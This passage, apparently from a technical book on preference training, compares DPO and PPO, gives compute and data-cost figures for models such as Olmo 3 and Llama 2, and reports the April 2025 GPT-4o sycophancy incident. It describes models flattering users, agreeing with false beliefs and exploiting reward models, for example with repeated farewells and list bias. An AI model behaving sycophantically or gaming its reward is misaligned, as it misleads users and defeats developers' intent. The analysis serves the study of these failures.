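The DPO loss contains only the two answers in each pair, so it places no direct limit on the probability of any other answer. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two 50% each and the third 0%. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. Any policy that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives the first answer 10% of the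 time and the unseen third answer 90% of the time. PPO cannot reach that policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

Rafailov and colleagues' proof assumes that the reference model gives every answer some probability. This example breaks that assumption, but the weakness also appears when it holds. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO limited the probability of such answers because it samples from the policy and applies the KL penalty to those samples.

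The policy drifts further from the reference model when each pair has only one label, as in most datasets. When several annotators label a pair and disagree, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a finite margin, where training can settle. With one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so only the shrinking gradient, the end of training or conflicting evidence from other pairs limits the drift.

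A mismatch between the answers in the dataset and those the model would write itself caused much of DPO's poor safety performance in an experiment with Llama 2 7B. Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. They began with a model trained on general instructions, whose answers differed in style from those in the comparisons. A separate evaluation model rated 41.6% of its answers safe before preference training, 55.4% after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. When the researchers first trained the model to imitate safe answers from SafeRLHF, which reduced the mismatch, DPO reached 71.8%.

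### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and the gap can widen while both become less probable. In the worked example, the logarithms were +2 and −1. If they were −2 and −5, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss still 0.554, but the policy would give the chosen answer about 14% of its original probability. The lost probability goes to other answers, which annotators may never have judged.

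The risk is greatest when the two answers are nearly the same, such as two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ in one digit. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower the probability of the wording they share. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes a remedy called DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the policy gives the chosen answer a lower probability than the reference model does. The Bielik team adopted this method after PPO with a Polish reward model failed to improve on DPO.

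DPO has caused a different problem in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO training on such a model ran normally but left it less accurate on benchmarks than the SFT model. The same recipe caused no such loss in a model without separate experts. The team suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks, because their settings suited the much larger updates of earlier training. When the team switched those mechanisms off, DPO made the answers more helpful and preserved the model's reasoning ability.

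### Wrong and doubtful labels

DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy orders badly, which also magnifies the effect of labelling mistakes. Suppose the policy correctly favours one answer by a margin of 2.2. Another label that confirms this order has a weight of 0.10, but a mistaken label that reverses it has a weight of 0.90, so at this margin one wrong label cancels nine right ones. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss has the same weakness, so bad labels also affect PPO.

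In the SafeRLHF experiment, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of removing doubtful pairs. When they dropped pairs in which both answers were unsafe, DPO's safety rate rose from 71.8% to 80.8%, and its helpfulness score rose from −1.62 to 2.46, where zero is the score of the dataset team's own model. Also dropping pairs in which both answers were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell to −2.86. Training on those pairs had taught the model which of two safe answers was more useful. The experiment does not isolate the effect of label errors, because even a correctly labelled pair of unsafe answers trains the model to make one of them more likely.

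Some developers replace the hard label with a probability. If p is the estimated chance that the first answer is better and m is its margin over the second, a simple loss of this kind is:

L = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

*Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of small open models from the French company Mistral AI, describes a loss that weights each answer by its probability of being preferred, p for one and 1 − p for the other. Unless p is 0 or 1, this loss is lowest at a finite margin, so a doubtful comparison no longer pushes the two answers apart without limit.

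### Fresh answers and single labels

Developers can reduce the mismatch by running DPO in rounds. The current policy generates new answers, a reward model or a person compares them, and the next round of DPO uses the latest policy as its reference model. In the SafeRLHF experiment, Xu and colleagues used a reward model for the comparisons. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO's. Helpfulness hardly improved, and after four rounds it was −2.96, compared with 4.47 for PPO from the same starting model.

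Online DPO does this continuously. For each prompt, the Ministral 3 policy writes two answers, and a reward model trained to compare pairs estimates which one people would prefer. An answer stuck in an endless loop automatically loses, which teaches the model to avoid a fault that may not appear in a fixed dataset. The Ministral 3 team found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO. It needs the reward model and sampling that DPO was designed to avoid, but not PPO's value model.

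Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method from 2024, uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of comparisons. Training raises the implicit reward of good answers above a baseline and lowers that of bad answers below it. A company can collect these labels with a thumbs-up button, without asking anyone to read two answers. However, the labels carry less information than comparisons, because they don't show which of two answers marked "good" is better.

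### DPO and PPO on the same data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares the two methods using the same starting models and the same comparisons, up to 60,908 per dataset. PPO did better on every dataset, and on one drawn from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, only PPO improved on the SFT model. Its advantage was largest in reasoning, coding and safety. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step without a prompt that showed them how, which may explain part of the gap. PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model to judge responses to general instructions.

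Xu and colleagues found that PPO did moderately better than DPO in conversation. They trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dataset that Rafailov and colleagues had used. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with ties for the rest. When they compared PPO with iterated DPO, the figures were 36% for PPO and 28% for iterated DPO. The gap was far wider on programming problems, as these success rates for versions of Code Llama show.

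| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 34 billion parameters | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| APPS introductory problems, 34 billion | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS introductory problems, 7 billion | 30.0% | not tested | 20.9% | 29.4% |

After one training pass over correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO's reward came from running the programs rather than from a model's prediction of human preferences, an advantage it would lack in ordinary conversation. The result is better evidence about learning from new attempts than about learning from annotators.

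PPO's results also depended heavily on tuning. With small batches and default settings, the 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved only 18% of the introductory APPS problems, far below the SFT model it started from. Rescaling the advantages raised the figure to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. A team without the time or computing power for such adjustments could easily get worse results from PPO than from DPO. Insufficient tuning may be why PPO looked weaker in the original DPO paper. The controlled English-language evidence suggests that carefully tuned PPO gives better results but DPO costs less. The Aya 23 case compares DPO with online training in 23 languages.

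### DPO in open models of 2025 and 2026

Recent open models often combine DPO with reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes models that went through DPO before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ministral 3's reasoning models went through GRPO first, then online DPO to improve their conversation. Online DPO raised the two larger models' scores on chat benchmarks. The smallest model gained little on public tests but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations. *Jais 2* (2026) describes Arabic models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained with both DPO and GRPO.

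Other teams leave DPO out. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the computing time behind a released model for Indian languages, including about 17,205 processor-hours for SFT and 763 for reinforcement learning, but it lists no DPO stage.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the clearest public account of how much compute DPO uses, with measurements for each stage of Olmo 3's development. The "Think" models write long reasoning before they answer, and the "Instruct" models answer directly. The figures are H100 hours for the final training runs.

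| Olmo 3 model | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,777 | 17 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 9,760 | 34 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 5,706 | 7 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 95,900 | 145 |

Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.05 million hours, so each of its DPO runs added less than 0.1% to that total. The ratios do not show how much compute PPO would have needed on the same comparisons, because the reinforcement learning used different data and had a different purpose. The reinforcement learning also raised instruction-following scores to 8 to 13 points above the DPO models' scores.

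Including trial runs, DPO took 67,269 hours across the project, about 35 times the total for the four final runs. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to the many approaches the team tested before choosing one. Because a DPO run takes little compute, a team can try many datasets and settings, and the trials together can use far more compute than training the final model.

For the Think models, the Olmo team took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B, a capable open model, and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker one. The team assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so no annotator had to choose between them. Training Olmo 3 to imitate more of the larger model's answers had made it worse, but the same answers became useful when paired with poor ones. The team calls this delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than the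 quality of either.

A large difference is not enough on its own. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares a varied preference dataset with five datasets, each built entirely from the answers of one stronger and one weaker model. The varied dataset raised a small model's average score on seven benchmarks by 3.18 percentage points. The other five raised it by 0.55 points on average, and the best of them by 1.32.

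Preferences can also pass from one model to another without any new comparisons. The Ministral 3 team trained its models to imitate a larger Mistral model and got substantially better results when the larger model had already been trained on preferences. The benefit remained after the smaller models had their own preference training.

Generating data with models also takes computing time. Morrison and colleagues put the total for generating and filtering Olmo 3's synthetic data, across SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, at about 4.9 million processor-hours on a different type of chip from the H100s used for DPO. They do not say how much of that went into the DPO pairs, but the four final DPO runs took fewer than 2,000 H100 hours in total.

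## GPT-4o in April 2025: user ratings that rewarded flattery

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

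The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI changed

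For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them in one model. During reinforcement learning, it scores the model's answers with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user increased sycophancy, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

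Adding a new signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.5 higher on the ratings signal. If the ratings signal has 40% of the total weight, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher overall (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3).

The incident shows that the combined update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI inferred that the user ratings contributed to this. Neither account reports how much weight the new signal had, how many ratings it was based on, or how a model trained without it behaved.

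### Why the checks passed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, trials by experts and an A/B test. The A/B test gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Results from the automated tests were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to check for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

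Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because both depended on what users liked in the short term.

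OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on trials more weight and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Some people stayed attached to GPT-4o's personality long after the rollback. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who found its successor cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day.

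### Do people prefer agreement?

Researchers had found signs of the problem in ordinary preference data before the incident. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 label the answers in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict annotators' choices from these features. No single feature changed the chance that an annotator preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though annotators also favoured truthful answers.

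In a second experiment, they wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 gave a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still won 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The team made the test deliberately severe by selecting each false answer from 4,096 attempts.

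*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), finds a weaker and less even preference. The researchers used a model to grade how far the answers in three datasets agreed with users' claims.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers imagining that they wrote the prompt | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
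| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Some of this agreement is appropriate because many users' claims are correct. For claims about morals or relationships that the grader judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so annotators there slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

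Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to thumbs-up data, because ordinary users judge answers in their own conversations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that people rating answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more than other raters will, since a user with a mistaken belief may mark down the answer that corrects it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture but does not test it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

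### How training amplifies a small preference

Optimisation can turn a slight preference among annotators into a large change in a model's behaviour. If annotators choose the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives that answer a score about 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy in the previous section multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that agreed with a false belief in 20% of its answers would then do so in 65%. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7%, so rarely giving in to users before preference training offers some protection. Real training runs stop short of the theoretical best policy, but they shift behaviour in the same direction.

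A majority preference for agreement does not always have this effect, because a few comparisons in which nearly everyone rejects a falsehood can outweigh many in which a slight majority prefers one. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs and reject it 95% of the time in a tenth. In log-odds, the nine leads add up to 1.8 and the one deficit is 2.9, so on average the reward model will favour correction.

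Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The team then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers per question grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the rest.

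Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But keeping the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model made repeated mistakes less likely. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference data cannot be its only source.

### An experiment with users' reactions

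Meta has published a controlled comparison of the kind missing from OpenAI's accounts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. These reactions cost nothing to label, but only about one message in a thousand receives one. The dataset had a million examples, of which 100,000 had received a heart, so collecting the positive examples would take about 100 million messages.

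A reward model trained on this data predicted how likely a response was to get a heart. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbot versions correlated almost perfectly (0.95) with the changes in reactions when Meta tested those versions on users. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because users rarely give them hearts.

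The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of this reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight of the "Love" reward | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

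The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also became more likely to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart when they sign off, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. Meta had not intended to reward this, and the model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Although the ratings were free, each training run took 256 H100 processors one to two days, or about 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours.

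### When a higher score means a worse answer

The farewells are an example of overoptimisation, in which a policy keeps raising its score by exploiting the reward model's errors while its answers get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect without paying for new human judgements. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality and used that model to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the original model.

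The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the true score R, measured from its starting value:

Best of n answers: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the policy is no better than when it started. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

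Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more improvement before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found a similar rise and fall with direct methods, which train without a separate reward model.

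A commercial product has since shown the same pattern. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot built on Llama 3.1. For version 12, a reward model scored the new answers higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, well above the usual 50–65%. But in the A/B test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

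GPT-4o's flattery may have come from using immediate approval as the training goal, rather than from errors in predicting that approval. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the model, so the ratings signal may have predicted their reactions correctly. If it did, a more accurate reward model would not have helped.

### Length and lists

Annotators' preferences about presentation cause similar problems. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used English dataset. When only one answer contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. That preference may be reasonable for a set of instructions, but a reward model can learn to favour lists everywhere. In controlled tests that rewrote answers to change one feature at a time, models used as judges chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version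 60.1% of the time. CharacterFlywheel's version 12 also used far more emojis, which its developers reduced by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of data.

### Attempts to reduce flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons that penalise unwanted features. They took existing pairs, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it more flattering, wordy or vague, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. After training on these pairs, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 32.5% of cases on average, down from 39.4%. For flattery, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap. This counts as a failure if human choices are treated as correct, but a developer who wants less flattery might welcome it.

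Replacing human judges with models can make the problem worse. In the same tests, people chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75–85% of the time on average. Written principles don't fully solve the problem either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between answers according to Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which discourage sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. This reward model scored each trait separately, so the researchers could find that weight and turn it into a penalty, which made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

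Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of annotators and checking before training whether the data rewards agreement with false claims, but they did not train a model on data corrected this way. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop preference training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, but they did not test it in training either. The penalty would also need a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a model can endorse a view by leaving information out.

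Recent models still agree with users too often, though the available scores come from different tests and do not show a trend. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 results in which seven model families agreed with users' wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Developers who check only their training comparisons would miss this increase, because the model receives the profile while in use.

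## Llama 2 and after: buying human comparisons in bulk

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters that outside developers could download and use. To train the chat versions, the company collected 1,418,091 human comparisons, about 22 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), gives the size of every batch and is the most detailed public record of a purchase on this scale.

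Meta first paid vendors to produce 27,540 new example answers for SFT. It set aside millions of examples from outside datasets because many lacked variety and quality. The researchers then compared 180 of the human answers with answers from the model trained on the vendors' data. The model's answers were often as good, so Meta decided to put more of its annotation effort into comparisons.

### How Meta collected the comparisons

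An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one. The answers came from two versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures to make them less alike. The annotator also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better/unsure. Conversations averaged 3.9 turns. InstructGPT's annotators had ranked up to nine answers per prompt, but Meta asked for a choice between two, mainly because this let it collect more varied prompts.

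Meta gave annotators separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. For safety, annotators focused on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and recorded which answers were safe. In 18% of the safety pairs only the chosen answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, because it assumed people would prefer the safer answer. The data therefore can't show how often annotators preferred the unsafe one.

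Candidates had to pass four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. In the second, they had to match Meta's judgement on 80% of the answers to questions about sensitive topics and ranking. The third had 31 questions on grading and ranking, and candidates had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26. In the last, they wrote answers that Meta's staff marked by hand. Like OpenAI, Meta hired people who already shared much of its view of a good answer.

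### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

Training a single reward model to judge both helpfulness and safety can be hard, because a detailed answer to a question about making a bomb may be both helpful and unsafe. Meta therefore trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. During reinforcement learning, the training program used the safety score if the prompt had a safety tag or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low.

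Meta also made use of the grades, which most developers discard. It added a margin, m, to the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m )

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. Without a margin, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. With m at 3, the loss falls to 0.69 only when the chosen answer's score is 3 higher, so training pushes the scores of clear winners and losers further apart. Smaller margins, from 0 to 1, raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.4%. Larger margins raised it further but made the model worse at judging close pairs.

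The final reward models' accuracy depended heavily on how clear the annotator's preference was.

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, both models did little better than chance. Annotators also agree less often about such pairs, so some of this error is to be expected. Specialisation did help, since the safety model predicted only 56.2% of the helpfulness choices. GPT-4, when asked which answer was better, matched 58.6% of the helpfulness choices and 58.1% of the safety choices.

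### More data and harder choices

The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561, the seventh had 84,388 and the last had 249,356. The final three batches made up 45% of the total. Meta says the batches grew because new annotators joined and existing ones worked faster with practice.

Meta's researchers trained reward models of several sizes as new batches of comparisons came in. Accuracy rose with both the amount of data and model size. It had not levelled off when collection ended, so Meta concluded that more comparisons would have brought further improvement.

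The later comparisons were harder to make, however. As the models improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers, so the share of pairs graded "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply and the share graded "significantly better" fell. Annotators also had more to read. Meta had asked for more complex prompts and longer conversations, and the average example, which contains the conversation so far and one answer, grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last.

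### Why old comparisons lose value

Meta trained five versions of the chat model with RLHF. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that answer as in SFT. After that, Meta added PPO. A reward model is reliable only on the kind of answers it has learned from, so Meta collected comparisons between answers from its latest models before each new round.

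Suppose an early model often ignores half of a question. Comparisons from that period train the reward model to favour complete answers. Once the model routinely answers every part, completeness no longer distinguishes its answers, and the reward model must score them on finer points that the old comparisons barely cover. DPO also works by changing the probabilities of the old answers, which has little direct effect on the current model's output if that model almost never produces them.

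Old data still has some uses. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its reward-model training because it saw no harm from them. The third version of its policy, trained only on answers from the second, got worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then mixed in the best answers from all earlier versions, which dealt with the problem. But reusing a whole set of comparisons for another model can fail. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes an unsuccessful attempt at Hugging Face with data from a small paid contract.

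Human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts, preferred ChatGPT on 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% ties. Excluding ties, Llama 2 won about 53% of the time. Its win rate was above 60% when GPT-4 was the judge, though on a different set of prompts. The human test included no coding or reasoning prompts, so the near-parity applies to ordinary requests.

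### What Llama 3 changed

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of collection and training and replaced PPO with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that DPO needed less computing than PPO for large models and did better on tests of following instructions. To deal with ageing data, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used mainly the latest batches for DPO.

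Meta also stopped training on close pairs and kept only pairs in which one response was graded "significantly better" or "better" than the other. Discarding the rest raises the cost of each usable comparison. If half the pairs in a batch are close, that cost doubles, and the proportion of close pairs tends to grow as the model improves.

After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could now improve it, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. Some prompts then had three ranked answers, with the edited one first and the rejected one last. The training data could therefore include an answer better than either of the original two.

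Meta made two changes to the DPO loss to address faults in training. It added an SFT term, with a weight of 0.2, to stop the chosen answers from becoming less probable. It also left formatting tokens out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so DPO was training the model to make them more and less likely at once. Meta suspected that this conflict caused some models to repeat their endings or stop abruptly.

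General English made up 82% of the comparisons, coding 6.9%, reasoning and tool use 5.9%, and multilingual data 5.2%. Meta gives these shares but not the total number of comparisons. If the total had matched Llama 2's, about 74,000 comparisons would have been multilingual, divided among all the languages covered.

### How a contract works

Meta has not published what it paid. Lambert's estimates in Interconnects for the Llama 2 comparisons range from $8 million to $25 million, partly because he corrected a calculation that had counted prompts instead of comparisons. That works out to roughly $6 to $18 for each of the 1.4 million comparisons. Lambert thought Meta had probably spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1, not counting all of its experiments.

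Most teams buy far fewer comparisons. In the RLHF book, Lambert describes a typical six-week purchase and puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. At $6 to $18 per comparison, that would buy about 28,000 to 83,000, fewer than Meta received in its final week.

The buyer first has to find a vendor with enough annotators. Vendors favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a new team may have to wait. They often discount a customer's first batches. The two sides then agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. If the work needs mathematicians or programmers, the buyer has to book them weeks ahead.

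Data then arrives every week. The buyer spends the first weeks on calibration, checking the early batches and working with the vendor to narrow the goals and improve the method. The buyer expects to throw away a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

This schedule is hard on inexperienced teams. A team must train on each batch and test the result within days to tell the vendor what to change. If its training code isn't ready, it can't simply postpone the work, because the vendor has planned its workforce weeks or months ahead. The team may pay for comparisons between answers from a model it doesn't trust, and its model may have changed by the time it can use them. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that contributed nothing to a final model.

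Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the results. As of 2026, no open model had come with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest releases of human comparisons for recent models are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, one of which a later case covers.

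### Human data against computing

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. They added up revenue estimates for large labelling vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the combined published costs of training six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

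The labelling total is the vendors' revenue from all their customers and all their work, including example answers and evaluations, and an unknown share of it comes from preference comparisons. The computing total covers only the final training run of each model and, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, leaves out experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres. If the developers' experiments and other models took total computing to more than 3.1 times the cost of those six runs, the conclusion would reverse. Trial runs multiplied the computing for Olmo 3's DPO stage about 35-fold. Nobody repeats a full pretraining run that often, so the ratio for a whole project must be lower, but it could plausibly still exceed 3.1. However, the labelling total also omits smaller vendors and developers' own staff.

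Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They warn that most of the 88-fold increase comes from Mercor, whose revenue started very low. The whole market can't have grown that much. Scale and Surge alone reportedly took in nearly $1.9 billion in 2024, so 88-fold growth would put the entire market at only about $21 million in 2023. By Lambert's estimates, Meta may have spent that much on Llama 2 alone.

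Their two case studies assume a price of $100 for each human-made example. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples, which would have cost $14 million at that price. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000. Both cases involve problems with checkable answers, and developers can often get such examples more cheaply from another model.

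Human comparisons look even more expensive relative to compute when only preference training is counted. The four final DPO runs for Olmo 3 took fewer than 2,000 H100 hours, which would cost less than $6,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Including every trial run would bring the bill to about $200,000, still well below the price of Lambert's smaller contract. Olmo 3 avoided the expense of human comparisons by using pairs made by models. The next case covers what such pairs cost.

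### From comparisons to graded exercises

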